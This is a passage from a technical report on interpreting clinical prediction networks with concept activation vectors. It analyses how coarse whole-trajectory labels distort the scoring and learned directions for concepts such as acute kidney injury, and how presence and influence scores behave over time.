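Some of these could be writing errors, but together they make it uncertain that all the published results come from the same network. Small differences between strategies are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

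### Why 30% has no clear meaning

If the patient with the 80-hour stay has AKI for 24 of those hours, a perfect detector flags exactly those 24. The whole-trajectory label marks all 80 hours as positive, so the detector's accuracy on this patient is 24/80, or 30%. A classifier that detects a fixed trait of the concept patients, such as a chronic illness, instead of AKI flags all 80 hours and scores 100%.

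Adding the controls does not help. If no control has AKI or the trait, both classifiers are right about every control hour. The perfect detector then has a balanced accuracy of 65%, while the classifier that detects the trait instead of AKI has 100%.

Nor does a score of 30% identify the perfect detector. Let p be the share of a concept patient's hours in which the concept is present, h the share of those hours that the classifier flags, and g the share of the remaining hours that it flags. Its accuracy on concept patients under whole-trajectory labels is

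A = p·h + (1 − p)·g.

The test measures A, but the analyst wants to know h and g. Several very different classifiers reach 30%:

| Hours with AKI, out of 80 | Hours the classifier flags | What it has learned |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | The 24 hours with AKI | Exactly the concept |
| 24 | 24 hours at random | Nothing about timing |
| 24 | 24 of the 56 hours without AKI | The reverse of the concept |
| 80 | 24 hours | The concept, but it misses 70% of it |

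Short episodes within longer stays are common. In *Cardiac biomarkers are associated with maximum stage of acute kidney injury*, a study of 138 intensive care patients, the median time from admission to the worst AKI stage was three days. Many patients therefore spend a day or more with milder injury or no injury before reaching their worst stage.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, worked out when an analyst can correct a score of this kind. They studied data in which some of the examples with a positive label are really negative. If the controls are clean, and the mislabelled hours resemble control hours, then g equals the false-alarm rate f on the controls, and the true hit rate is

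h = [ A − (1 − p)·f ] / p.

In the NSAID result, the classifier's hit rate depends heavily on p. If accuracy is 60% on both groups, the classifier flags 60% of the hours in concept patients and wrongly flags 40% of the hours in controls. If drug toxicity is present throughout the concept patients' stays, the hit rate is 60%, which is poor. If it is present half the time, the hit rate is 80%. If it is present a third of the time, the hit rate is 100%, though with many false alarms.

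AUROC has the same problem. With clean controls, a detector that ranks every concept hour above every other hour has a true AUROC of 1, but if the concept is present 30% of the time, its measured AUROC is 0.65.

The formula does not solve the problem for hospital data. Jain and colleagues tested their corrections with at most a quarter of the positive labels wrong, whereas in the AKI example 70% are wrong. Their assumption about the mislabelled examples is also doubtful here, because a concept patient's hours before AKI may already look different from a control's, and a classifier that has learned a fixed trait relies on that difference.

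Another approach is to score each stay as a whole by checking only whether the classifier flags at least one hour of a concept patient's stay and none of a control's. This removes the unfair penalty on the perfect detector, but it doesn't measure timing, so the AKI detector and the fixed-trait classifier would both get a perfect score. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey of learning from labels on groups of items, points out that two classifiers can both label every group correctly while only one of them labels the items inside correctly.

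### Did the end-point direction overfit?

Mincu and colleagues suggest that the end-point and difference strategies overfit to the last hour of the window, which is possible. According to the appendix, each recurrent layer has 200 units, so the end-point classifier had 200 weights to fit 161 examples. With that many weights, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

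On test patients, the direction's accuracy was still high at the hour that matched the training examples and fell only when the other hours were included. Random or reversed flagging is therefore unlikely to explain the 30%. The classifier responds to something that is usually present at the time of stage 2 AKI and often absent at other times. This pattern could come from overfitting to that hour or from correctly detecting a condition that appears late in the stay.

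An analyst could distinguish these cases by looking at which hours the classifier flags. If the flags begin as creatinine starts to rise and continue while it stays high, the direction tracks AKI and the 30% is not a defect. If they appear only in the final hour or two, even though creatinine has been abnormal for a day, the direction is too narrow.

The same objection applies to the preference for the full-window strategy. Under whole-trajectory labels, a better score on concept patients means only that the classifier flags more of their hours. If AKI is present for 24 of 80 hours, a perfect detector scores 30%, while a classifier that flags 48 hours scores 60% even though at least half of its flags are wrong. A direction for severe illness in general would tend to score well by flagging extra hours like this.

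Mincu and colleagues write that the full-window strategy "consistently leads to better generalization across time points". Their synthetic results, where the hourly labels are correct, don't support this. For both concepts, the full window did better in the first layer and the end point did better in the second and third. The claimed advantage appears only in the clinical data, where a classifier can score well against the labels by flagging everything. The full-window direction may still be better for AKI, but this comparison can't establish that.

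They also infer from the result that most hours in their windows were relevant to the concept. Accuracy was similar for 12-hour and 24-hour windows, which fits that inference because we would expect it if the illness was already visible a day ahead. But we would equally expect it if the concept patients had differed from the controls all along.

Correct hourly labels would fix the scoring, but a high score could still come from something that accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this on a network for photographs in *Probing the Probes*. They trained a classifier to detect a concept, such as horses, and collected 50 pictures without horses that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish these mistakes from other pictures without horses, so it never saw a horse in training. Across 148 concepts, the second classifiers detected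 the concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The directions learned by the two sets of classifiers were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical.

Photographs and hospital records differ, so 74% is not a threshold for clinical concepts. Still, it suggests that the 61 to 65% accuracy for antibiotics could easily come from something other than infection.

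### Choosing the hours

The end-point strategy suits a concept that the record confirms at a particular hour, such as stage 2 AKI. It gives one example per patient, so long stays don't count for more than short ones, but it needs many patients. Generative models of health records also usually use the final state, according to *PedsFM* (2026), which describes such a model for children's records and compares this choice with averaging the activations over the whole trajectory. An analyst could similarly average over a window, which would use all of its hours and still give one example per patient, but would dilute anything brief.

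The full-window strategy makes sense when there are few patients and the concept probably lasts for the whole window. It is safest when the window is short and all of a patient's hours are in either the training set or the test set.

The difference strategy performed worst on the synthetic data, but it is the only one of the three designed to remove fixed differences between patients, which is an advantage when the controls are imperfectly matched. It requires a start point before the onset, and it cannot work for sex or for a chronic illness that does not change during the stay.

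Whole-trajectory labels are right for traits that last throughout. For anything with an onset, leaving the uncertain hours unlabeled is often better. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) does this for predictions of organ failure. A time step is positive if the record shows failure within the prediction horizon. It is negative only if the record shows no failure and confirms at least once that the patient was stable. The paper excludes every other time step from training and evaluation. For the AKI concept, an analyst could similarly label only the hours at which a creatinine test confirms injury or normal function. But the confirmed hours come mostly from the patients whom staff test most often.

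*In-Hospital Stroke Risk-State Classification from PPG-Derived Hemodynamic Features* (2026) leaves out uncertain time around a documented stroke, using measurements from an optical sensor of blood flow. With a warning period of 300 minutes and, for illustration, a buffer of 30 minutes on each side of its start, the labels would be:

| Minutes before the documented stroke | Label |
|---|---|
| 480 to 330 | Normal |
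| 330 to 270 | None |
| 270 to 15 | Warning |
| 15 to 0 | None |

The normal and warning periods both come from the run-up to the same stroke, so a fixed trait of the patient cannot separate them. The same design would work for a concept direction whenever the record gives a usable onset time. Late hours also differ from early ones for other reasons, such as how much of the record the network has processed, so the analyst should check that the classifier does not tell them apart equally well in control patients.

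## What coarse labels do to the learned direction

If an analyst trains on whole-trajectory labels instead of only testing with them, the wrong labels change the learned direction. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether patients with the concept already differed from the controls before the concept began.

### Averaging hours with and without the concept

The simplest concept direction is the mean activation over all hours labelled positive minus the mean over all control hours. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) applied this difference of means to large image networks. It produced directions similar to those from the usual linear classifier and was 46 times faster on average.

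The effect of wrong labels on this difference takes only a few lines of algebra. (The algebra and worked examples in this part and the next two are original derivations, not results from the cited papers.) Let p be the share of positively labelled hours in which the concept is really present. Let m₁ be the mean activations in those hours, m₀′ the mean in the same patients' other hours, and m₀ the mean in the controls. The positive group's mean is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀′, so the learned difference is

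D = p·(m₁ − m₀) + (1 − p)·(m₀′ − m₀).

If concept patients look just like controls until the concept begins, then m₀′ = m₀ and the second term is zero. The remaining term, p·(m₁ − m₀), is shorter than the true difference but points the same way. The lost length doesn't matter in itself, because analysts rescale the direction to length one anyway, but the weaker signal makes the estimated direction noisier. At p = 0.3, an analyst needs at least about 11 times (1/0.3²) as many independent examples for the same precision. In the synthetic series that Mincu and colleagues built, concept patients do look just like controls until the concept begins.

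Some control hours may also contain the concept, for example when a patient has an untreated infection. If a share q of them do, and the hours are otherwise alike, the difference becomes (p − q)·(m₁ − m₀). With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, a fifth of the full difference remains. If q were larger than p, the direction would point the opposite way.

### When concept patients were different all along

Patients in hospital are rarely so well matched. Let c = m₁ − m₀′ be the effect of the concept within a patient, and d = m₀′ − m₀ the difference between concept patients and controls when the concept is absent. Substituting these into the formula gives

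D = p·c + d.

The wrong labels dilute the concept but not the patient difference, because d is present in every hour that the concept patients contribute.

Suppose a layer has two activations, the first responding to infection and the second to age. If the concept effect is (2, 0) and the patient difference is (0, 1), a perfect infection direction would point along the first axis.

| Share of positive hours with the concept | Learned difference | Angle from the true direction |
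|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 27° |
| 0.75 | (1.5, 1) | 34° |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 45° |
| 0.3 | (0.6, 1) | 59° |
| 0.25 | (0.5, 1) | 63° |
| 0.1 | (0.2, 1) | 79° |

The row for 0.3 corresponds to the patient with AKI for 24 of 80 hours. At that share, the "infection" direction is mostly an age direction. Even with every label correct, the direction is 27 degrees off, so perfect hourly labels would not make up for badly chosen controls. Better labels and better controls can substitute for each other to some extent. From p = 0.25, the analyst can reduce the error to 45 degrees either by doubling p or by halving the patient difference through closer matching.

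The tilt can make the classifier flag concept patients from admission, before the onset. If the analyst learns the direction at p = 0.25 and puts the cutoff halfway between the two group means, a typical hour from a concept patient before the onset is on the positive side. In this example, that happens whenever p is below one half.

The influence score can also be high for a concept that has no effect on the prediction, which is a worse error. Suppose the AKI probability responds to age and not to infection, so its gradient is (0, 1). Along the true infection direction, the influence score is 0, which is correct. Along the direction learned at p = 0.25, which is (0.45, 0.89) after rescaling, the score is 0.89. The analyst would wrongly conclude that infection raises the prediction.

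The controls matter a lot here because m₀ enters the formula at full weight, however small p is. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn that concept directions in general can depend strongly on a fairly arbitrary choice of non-concept examples, and that earlier work largely overlooked this. To illustrate the worst case, they altered a direction in an image network and pushed its sensitivity scores toward the sign they wanted.

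### Comparing hours within the same patient

The patient difference disappears if the analyst compares each patient's hours with the concept to the same patient's hours without it. This contrast, m₁ − m₀′, equals c exactly, which is (2, 0) in the example. It works best to compute the difference for each patient and then average over patients. If the analyst pools the hours instead, patients with long illnesses count for more in one mean than in the other, and some of the patient difference returns.

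This requires only a rough onset time. Suppose the concept looks the same throughout and is present in a share r of the hours marked "after" and a share s of those marked "before". The contrast is then (r − s)·c, so with shares of 80% and 20% it has 60% of its full length and the same direction. An error of a few hours in the onset is therefore much less harmful than a poor control group.

The drawback is that the comparison also picks up changes over time. If the last 24 hours of the 80-hour stay have AKI, they come on average 40 hours later than the other 56. Anything that changes over 40 hours in hospital becomes part of the contrast, including the length of the record the network has processed and the drugs, fluids and procedures the patient has received. If these changes raise a third activation by 0.025 per hour, the contrast becomes (2, 0, 1), which is again 27 degrees off.

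The analyst can use control patients to remove the drift, by measuring how controls change between the same hours of their stays and subtracting that from the change in concept patients. The difference strategy of Mincu and colleagues in effect does this, and their matching on time to the end point should make the intervals similar. Their synthetic data had no patient difference to remove, so the subtraction could only add noise there.

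The correction fails if the drift differs between the groups, and treatment makes that likely. Staff give patients antibiotics and fluids because they are infected, so treatment accumulates faster in the concept group. The contrast then represents both infection and its treatment. If every infected patient in the data receives treatment, relabelling hours cannot separate the two. Patients who received antibiotics to prevent infection during surgery could help, though they differ from the others in having had surgery.

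### What changes with a fitted classifier

Most analysts fit a linear classifier, often a logistic one, which estimates the probability of a positive label from a weighted sum of the activations. Unlike a difference of means, which depends only on the centers of the two groups, a logistic classifier also depends on how widely the activations vary around those centers.

If the activations in both groups follow bell curves with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together, then with enough data the logistic weights approach

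w ∝ Σ⁻¹·D.

Statisticians call this expression Fisher's discriminant. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that it points in the same direction as D only when the activation dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

In the example at p = 0.25, the difference of means is D = (0.5, 1), which is 63 degrees off. If the age activation has a variance of 4 within each group and the infection activation has a variance of 1, dividing by the variances gives (0.5, 0.25), which is only 27 degrees off. If the variances are swapped, the result is (0.125, 1), which is 83 degrees off. A fitted classifier can therefore reduce or increase the error, depending on which activations are noisy.

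Whole-trajectory labels tend to increase it. They put hours with and without infection into the same group, which adds variance along the infection axis. If both activations start with a variance of 1, the mixture adds p·(1 − p)·2² = 0.75 to the infection activation in the concept group, or 0.375 when averaged over two groups of equal size. Fisher's discriminant then gives (0.5/1.375, 1), about (0.36, 1), and the error grows from 63 to 70 degrees. (These numbers are again an original calculation. A logistic classifier would not match them exactly, because a mixture of ill and healthy hours does not follow a single bell curve.)

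The learned direction also depends on the classifier's settings. Schnoor and colleagues show that the direction found by ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. In the example, strengthening the penalty would move the direction from about 70 degrees back to 63 for the same patients. Some penalty is often unavoidable because the estimated Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than activations, as in the AKI end-point strategy, which has 161 examples and 200 activations per layer. Estimating Σ can also make the direction less accurate. In tests by Schmalwasser and colleagues, the difference of means was more accurate than the full Fisher method on several image networks.

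A theoretical argument also supports the cruder method. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, studied training on two groups that each contain some examples that belong in the other. They call a loss ℓ symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, where z is the classifier's confidence, positive if it agrees with the label and negative if it disagrees. With a symmetric loss, the classifier that minimizes the balanced error on the corrupted labels also minimizes it on the correct ones. The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is not symmetric, so corrupted labels may change which classifier minimizes it.

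The simplest symmetric loss is 1 − z. With groups of equal size and weights of fixed length, minimizing it gives the difference of means, as writing out the average loss shows. The difference of means therefore has a guarantee that a logistic classifier lacks, but this guarantee depends on the mislabelled hours looking like correctly labelled control hours. Neither method removes differences between the patients in the two groups.

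### How a good detector gets a low AUROC

AUROC falls under coarse labels in a way that is easy to calculate when the hours before onset resemble control hours. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the general formula. If a share α of the positive group and a share β of the negative group are really of the other kind, then

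measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β)/2.

Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.95, the concept is present in 30% of the positively labelled hours, and the controls are clean. Then α = 0.7, β = 0, and the measured AUROC is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.35 = 0.635. In 30% of the comparisons, an hour with the concept is paired with a control hour, and the detector ranks 95% of these pairs correctly. The other 70% compare two hours without the concept, so the detector ranks the positively labelled hour higher only half the time.

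The formula also implies that the detector with the highest AUROC on the coarse labels has the highest true AUROC. An analyst can therefore use these labels to choose between detectors without knowing p, as long as the assumption about the hours before onset holds. Estimating a detector's true AUROC does require p. A measured AUROC of 0.635 corresponds to a true AUROC of 0.95 if p is 0.3, 0.77 if p is 0.5, and 0.635 if every label is right.

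For the antibiotics concept, Mincu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.73 in the third layer, using the 24 hours before AKI. The true AUROC could also be 0.73, but it would be about 0.97 if infection was present in half of the concept patients' hours and the formula applies.

When the hours before onset differ from control hours, the measured score can be misleadingly high. Suppose a second detector partly responds to age, and so ranks concept patients' hours before onset above control hours 90% of the time. Its measured AUROC is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.915, far above the first detector's 0.635, although it is worse at telling when the concept is present. Comparing hours within concept patients would expose the problem, but requires some onset times.

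### Why 600 hours may be worth 73

Full-window labels produce a lot of training examples, but hours from the same patient are not independent, so each extra one adds little information.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. If n examples come in clusters of k, and any two examples in a cluster have correlation ρ, their mean is as precise as one from

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

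independent examples. Take 600 hours from 60 patients, ten hours each, and suppose the correlation is 0.8. The 600 hours are worth 600 / 8.2, or about 73. The correlation is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measured value, and in practice neighboring hours would be more alike than distant ones.

Adding more hours from the same patients barely helps. With 100 hours each instead of ten, the 60 patients provide 6,000 hours, equivalent to about 75 independent examples. More hours per patient cannot raise this above 75, the number of patients divided by the correlation. Taking five hours each from 120 patients keeps the original total of 600 hours but makes them equivalent to 143 independent examples. At the same assumed correlation, the 599 concept samples that Mincu and colleagues took from 81 admissions for the 24-hour AKI window would be equivalent to about 98.

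Label errors also cluster by patient. A whole-trajectory label mislabels every hour before a patient's onset, so the errors cannot average out within that patient. An analyst who shuffles labels to estimate what a classifier achieves by chance should therefore shuffle them between patients and keep each patient's hours together. Shuffling single hours breaks up the clusters and underestimates chance performance, which makes the direction learned from the real labels look more significant than it is.

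### Correcting for label errors that vary over time

A whole-trajectory label is more likely to be wrong early in a stay than late, because more of the patients with the concept have reached its onset by the later part of the stay. *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues, 2024) develops a correction for label errors whose rate changes over time. One of its motivating cases is a hospital record that becomes less accurate when the ward is busy or a patient is deteriorating.

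They describe the errors at time step t with a noise matrix Q_t. Each row stands for a true label and gives the probability of each recorded label, so the rows add up to one. Suppose that at some hour, 30% of the hours without the concept carry a positive label, while hours with the concept are always labelled correctly:

| | Recorded as absent | Recorded as present |
|---|---|---|
| Truly absent | 0.7 | 0.3 |
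| Truly present | 0 | 1 |

The correction, called the forward loss, compares the recorded label with the predicted chance of a positive label, rather than the predicted chance that the concept is present. Suppose the classifier gives the concept a 20% chance of being present at this hour. The chance of a positive label is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Training compares 0.44, rather than 0.2, with the recorded label and sums the losses over all time steps. The classifier can therefore keep its estimate at 20% and still fit labels that are positive 44% of the time, whereas a classifier trained without the correction would learn to output 0.44.

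Nagaraj and colleagues prove that, in expectation, minimizing this loss on the recorded labels gives the classifier that best fits the true labels. The proof assumes that the analyst knows Q_t, which is unusual, so they also estimate it from the data. Their best method trains a second network alongside the classifier to output the matrix for each time step.

They tested the methods by adding errors to 30% of the labels in datasets they treated as clean. On one set of movement-sensor recordings, where errors became more common over time for one class and less common for the other, accuracy was 70.6% without correction, 85.1% with the best correction that assumed a constant error rate, and 95.8% with their method. On sleep recordings, their method barely improved on the constant-rate method (70.4% compared with 70.3%). The correction can work very well when its assumptions are true, as they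 were in these tests because the experimenters generated the errors to match them.

Whole-trajectory labels violate two of the assumptions, according to checks made for this report. One assumption is that labels are right more often than wrong, which Nagaraj and colleagues express by requiring the largest entries of Q_t to be on the diagonal. With equal numbers of concept patients and controls, half the labels are wrong in any hour before the first onset, because no patient has the concept yet but half are labeled positive. The error rate among patients without the concept falls as more patients reach onset, and is one third when half of the concept patients have reached it. An analyst who knew Q_t exactly could still correct for an error rate of one half, but estimating Q_t from the same labels would be much harder.

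An easy solution is to add controls. With three controls for every concept patient, only a quarter of the labels are wrong before the first onset.

Adding more controls does not fix the other violation, which is of the feature-independence assumption. The proof requires that, once the true label is known, the patient's data give no further information about the recorded label. Under whole-trajectory labels, an hour when the concept is absent is labeled incorrectly if it comes from a concept patient before onset, and correctly if it comes from a control. If anything in the data distinguishes the two kinds of patient, such as age, it also predicts which labels are wrong.

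The correction fails completely if the classifier can recognize concept patients. Suppose Q_t gives a 50% chance of a wrong label at an early hour when the concept is absent, and let h be the predicted probability that the concept is present. All of these patients' labels at that hour are positive, so the best fit satisfies h × 1 + (1 − h) × 0.5 = 1, which gives h = 1. The classifier therefore predicts that the concept is certainly present in patients who do not have it yet. If it could not distinguish the patients, their labels would look like coin flips and the best fit would be h = 0, which is right. So the forward loss works when the patient difference is zero, but the difference of means already has the right direction then. The forward loss may still be worth using there because it gives better probabilities and a better cutoff.

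Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may be hard to verify and that they use one noise function for every sequence in a dataset. Later work often models errors the same way. *TimeLAVA* (2026), a method for judging how valuable each part of a time-series dataset is for training, also tests on labels with error rates that depend on time, and it uses clean labels for validation. Hospital analysts usually have no clean hourly labels to validate with. For medical images, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats errors that depend on the input as more realistic.

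*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives conditions under which a classifier trained on labels with input-dependent errors still ranks examples correctly. One condition is that the error rates for true positives and true negatives add up to less than one for every input. This fails if a patient's membership in the concept group can be identified from the activations, because the error rate for that patient's hours before onset is then already one.

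Another approach is to find the wrong labels and change them. Li, Luo and Aickelin (2025), in *Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records*, sort training examples by how badly a network fits them. They keep the labels that fit well, blend doubtful ones with the network's own predictions, and ignore the worst. On two hospital datasets, they report the largest advantage over other methods when errors were frequent. But they correct one label per series, not one per hour, and the sorting relies on networks learning correct labels first because these follow simpler patterns. With whole-trajectory labels, "this patient is old" may be a simpler pattern than "this patient has an infection now". The network would then fit the wrong labels well, and the method would keep them.

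### When one direction is not enough

All of this assumes that the concept looks much the same in every hour it is present, but many illnesses have phases. Sepsis, for example, may begin with a fever and a fast heartbeat and later cause low blood pressure, organ failure and sometimes a low temperature.

Suppose a layer represents control hours at (0, 0), a concept's early phase at (2, 0) and its late phase at (−2, 1). If the concept's hours are split evenly between the two phases, their mean is (0, 0.5), so the learned direction, scaled to unit length, is (0, 1). An early hour scores zero along this direction, the same as a control. Correct hourly labels would not help, because the direction would still average two patterns that partly cancel. The end-point strategy would learn only the late phase, so it could also look overfitted when tested at other hours.

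Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), replace the direction with a region of activation space that can have several separate parts. They assume only that nearby points tend to agree on whether the concept is present. To measure nearness they use a kernel, a function that is large for close points and small for distant ones, and define the concept density at activations a as

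ρ(a) = average kernel value between a and the concept examples − average kernel value between a and the controls.

A positive density means that a point is closer, on the whole, to the concept examples than to the controls. With the kernel exp(−distance²), the density in the sepsis example is 0.48 at the early phase, 0.49 at the late phase and −0.99 at the controls, so both phases count as the concept. In practice, the method uses a support vector classifier with such a kernel, which finds a curved boundary without comparing each new point to every example.

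One of their tests used electrocardiograms cut into single heartbeats. A network classified each beat as normal or abnormal, and the concepts were four kinds of abnormal beat, labeled by cardiologists. The curved boundaries were more accurate than flat ones at detecting the concepts, especially in the network's deeper layers. Each label applied to a single beat, so this test did not involve the problem of unknown timing.

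They also propose replacing the TCAV score with the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the region. On the heartbeats, this share had a correlation of 0.99 with the true share of examples showing each concept, compared with 0.74 for TCAV. The comparison favors the new score because it directly estimates how often a concept is present, while TCAV measures the concept's influence on the prediction.

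Coarse labels are at least as harmful to regions as to directions. If the analyst labels a concept patient's healthy hours as positive, the region can expand to include them. The hours of a single stay also tend to form a tight cluster, which a curved boundary can surround, so the region may end up enclosing individual patients' clusters. Regions are therefore most useful when there are many patients and the hourly labels are fairly reliable. If the record separates the phases, as rising and falling creatinine does for AKI, it is simpler to learn one direction for each phase and see whether the directions agree.

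## Reading the presence and influence scores over time

Once an analyst has a concept direction, they can compute the presence and influence scores at every hour of a patient's stay and plot them next to the predicted risk.

### The formulas

At time step t, the presence score is

presence(t) = a(t)·v / ‖a(t)‖,

where a(t) holds the activations, v is the concept direction scaled to length one, and ‖a(t)‖ is the length of a(t). In words, multiply each activation by the matching entry of v, add up the products, and divide by the length of the activations. The result is a cosine, so it lies between −1 and 1. Kim and colleagues used the same measure to sort photographs. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

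Mincu and colleagues give this formula but use another version throughout, based on how the activations changed over a lag L:

change score(t) = [a(t) − a(t−L)]·v / ‖a(t) − a(t−L)‖.

The lag for hospital patients was 24 hours, so the score shows whether the activations have moved toward the concept since the same time the day before.

The influence score is the sensitivity from TCAV, computed at a single hour:

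influence(t) = ∇h(a(t))·v,

where h is now the AKI probability. Kim and colleagues instead take the gradient of the logit, the unbounded number z that the network turns into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in its last step. By the chain rule, the two versions differ by a factor that depends only on the predicted risk:

influence(t) = p(1 − p) × (∇z·v).

Suppose a layer's two activations are (4, 0) at hour 16 and (4, 3) at hour 40, and the infection direction is (0.6, 0.8).

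- The presence score at hour 40 is (0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3) / 5 = 0.96.
- The activations changed by (0, 3) in 24 hours, so the change score is (0.8 × 3) / 3 = 0.8.
- If the logit's gradient is (1, 0.5), its sensitivity along the direction is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. At a predicted risk of 30%, the influence score is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.21, so moving the activations by 0.1 along the direction raises the risk to about 32.1%.

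### Results on synthetic and hospital data

On the synthetic series, with a lag of 25 steps, the average change score was negative before the concept's onset and jumped above zero when the concept appeared. The influence scores also separated the two concepts, as only the second concept's scores spread away from zero for the second outcome.

The negative scores before onset are a little odd. If the concept is absent, the activations should move neither toward it nor away from it, and the score should stay near zero. Perhaps the network was encoding the concept's absence with increasing confidence. Either way, the sign of the change score indicates the direction of movement, not whether the concept is present.

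For the hospital concepts, Mincu and colleagues averaged the change score over patients at only two time points, so most of the evidence about timing comes from individual patients they chose as illustrations.

For AKI, the average presence score was higher in concept patients than in controls, and it rose in the 48 hours before stage 2 AKI. In the example patient, it began to rise around hour 30, about 48 hours before stage 2. The influence score was positive in all the samples and time points examined, as expected for a deliberately circular concept.

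The results for the painkillers (NSAIDs) were much weaker. The average score was slightly higher just before AKI than when patients received the drug, but control patients had similar scores near their own AKI. Influence at the time of AKI was small and its pattern less clear. Mincu and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent the drugs' effect poorly or that the model may make little use of it.

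They also show a patient whose score rose after the drug, beyond a band of one standard deviation around the scores from shuffled labels. This test is lenient because, if the shuffled scores follow a bell curve, about one in six lies above the band by chance, and a plot with three layers and dozens of hours has many scores that could exceed it by chance.

For antibiotics, the average score was again higher at the time of AKI than when the drug appeared. In the patient whose activations aligned with the concept direction only near the AKI, the predicted risk was still low when the antibiotic appeared. The influence scores indicated some effect on the prediction.

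### Does the score follow the concept or the predicted risk?

The AKI score's rise at 48 hours is suspicious because the model's prediction horizon is also 48 hours, so the predicted risk should start to climb at about that point. There is no particular reason for a score that detects existing kidney injury to rise then, although milder AKI may have begun before stage 2. Mincu and colleagues say that the score seems to reflect the predicted risk. An "infection" score that did the same would add no information about infection beyond the predicted risk.

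The NSAID results also fit this interpretation. The score rose in both groups, as a score that follows risk should, because both were approaching AKI. In another example, the score rose when the patient received the drug, and the model raised a false alarm at the same moment. The score may have followed the mistaken risk estimate, or the network may have detected the drug and raised the risk in response.

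The late rise for antibiotics has at least three possible explanations: a worsening infection, slow kidney damage from a drug, or rising predicted risk. The last seems the simplest because it also accounts for the other two concepts, but the published examples aren't enough to show which is right.

The scores can also reflect treatment. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient on a ventilator whose breath volume of 500 ml was normal but associated with high risk. Staff tend to set a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, for more serious cases.

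The influence score can mislead in the same way. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. The class "striped triangles" depended on stripes and shape, and the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not rely on color. The direction for "red" still had a high influence score, because it overlapped with the direction for "triangle". Directions for "infection" and "severe illness" could overlap just as much.

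For a concept such as infection, one partial check is to compare patients who have a confirmed infection but a low predicted risk with uninfected patients at high risk. If the presence scores are low in the first group and high in the second, the curve is following risk.

### When the change score falls silent

If the activations in the worked example stay at (4, 3) until hour 64, the presence score is still 0.96, but the change over the past 24 hours is (0, 0), so the change score is zero divided by zero. Real activations always fluctuate a little, so the formula does return a number, but it reflects only the direction of the fluctuation. In a layer with 200 activations, a change in a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.07 with v. The change score can therefore be close to zero for a patient who has been infected for three days, just as it can for one who was never infected.

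A longer lag postpones the problem but makes the onset harder to locate. It also leaves a longer gap at the start of the record, since a 24-hour lag gives no score for the first day. Plotting both the presence and change scores makes more sense, because a high presence score with a change score near zero suggests a steady state.

### When the influence score shrinks

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a predicted risk of 50% and approaches zero as the risk nears 0% or 100%. With a logit sensitivity of 1, the influence score is 0.25 at a risk of 50% but only about 0.02 at 98%. The score is therefore smallest when the model is most confident, which is often when a clinician most wants an explanation.

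Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, propose a remedy that uses more than the slope at one point. In one version, the analyst subtracts an amount λ of the concept from the activations and measures how far the probability falls, h(a) − h(a − λv). Suppose the risk is 98%, which is a logit of 3.89, and the logit sensitivity is 1 everywhere. Removing four units of the concept lowers the logit to −0.11 and the risk to 47%, a fall of 51 percentage points. Multiplying the influence score by four gives an estimate of only about 8 points. The result depends on λ, though, and a large subtraction may produce activations that no real patient would have.

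The factor also affects how to read the shape of an influence curve. In the synthetic model, a single weighted sum converts the last recurrent layer's activations into logits, so the logit's gradient in that layer is the same for every series at every time step. The influence curve there is therefore p(1 − p) multiplied by a constant. This follows from the formula, though Mincu and colleagues do not discuss it. They interpret the low influence scores before onset as reflecting the concept's absence, but in that layer a low predicted risk would produce low scores even if the concept were present.

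For the same reason, "positive throughout" can be weaker evidence than it sounds. If the gradient is constant, the sign of the influence score can't vary between patients or hours, so a thousand positive scores amount to one finding. In earlier layers the gradient isn't constant, and scores can differ in sign. Nicolson and colleagues found that the direction for a cross shape had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although classifiers detected every shape concept in each layer with over 93% accuracy.

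Counting only the signs of the influence scores also discards their size. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, with the bars' color chosen independently, and it was right on every test image. Color nevertheless had small influence scores that TCAV counted as significant in two of the three layers. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that more examples may not help, because they make the estimated direction more stable but can still leave the sign random if the true influence is close to zero. *α-TCAV* replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, on which a score near zero counts as about one half.

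### One hour at a time

The influence score at hour 40 measures the effect of changing the activations at that hour. If an infection began at hour 20 and the network has carried its effects forward since then, the score does not measure what the earlier hours contributed. The analyst could instead take the gradient of the hour-40 prediction with respect to the hour-20 activations, but such gradients can shrink quickly. If each hour passes on 90% of the effect, about 12% is left after 20 hours.

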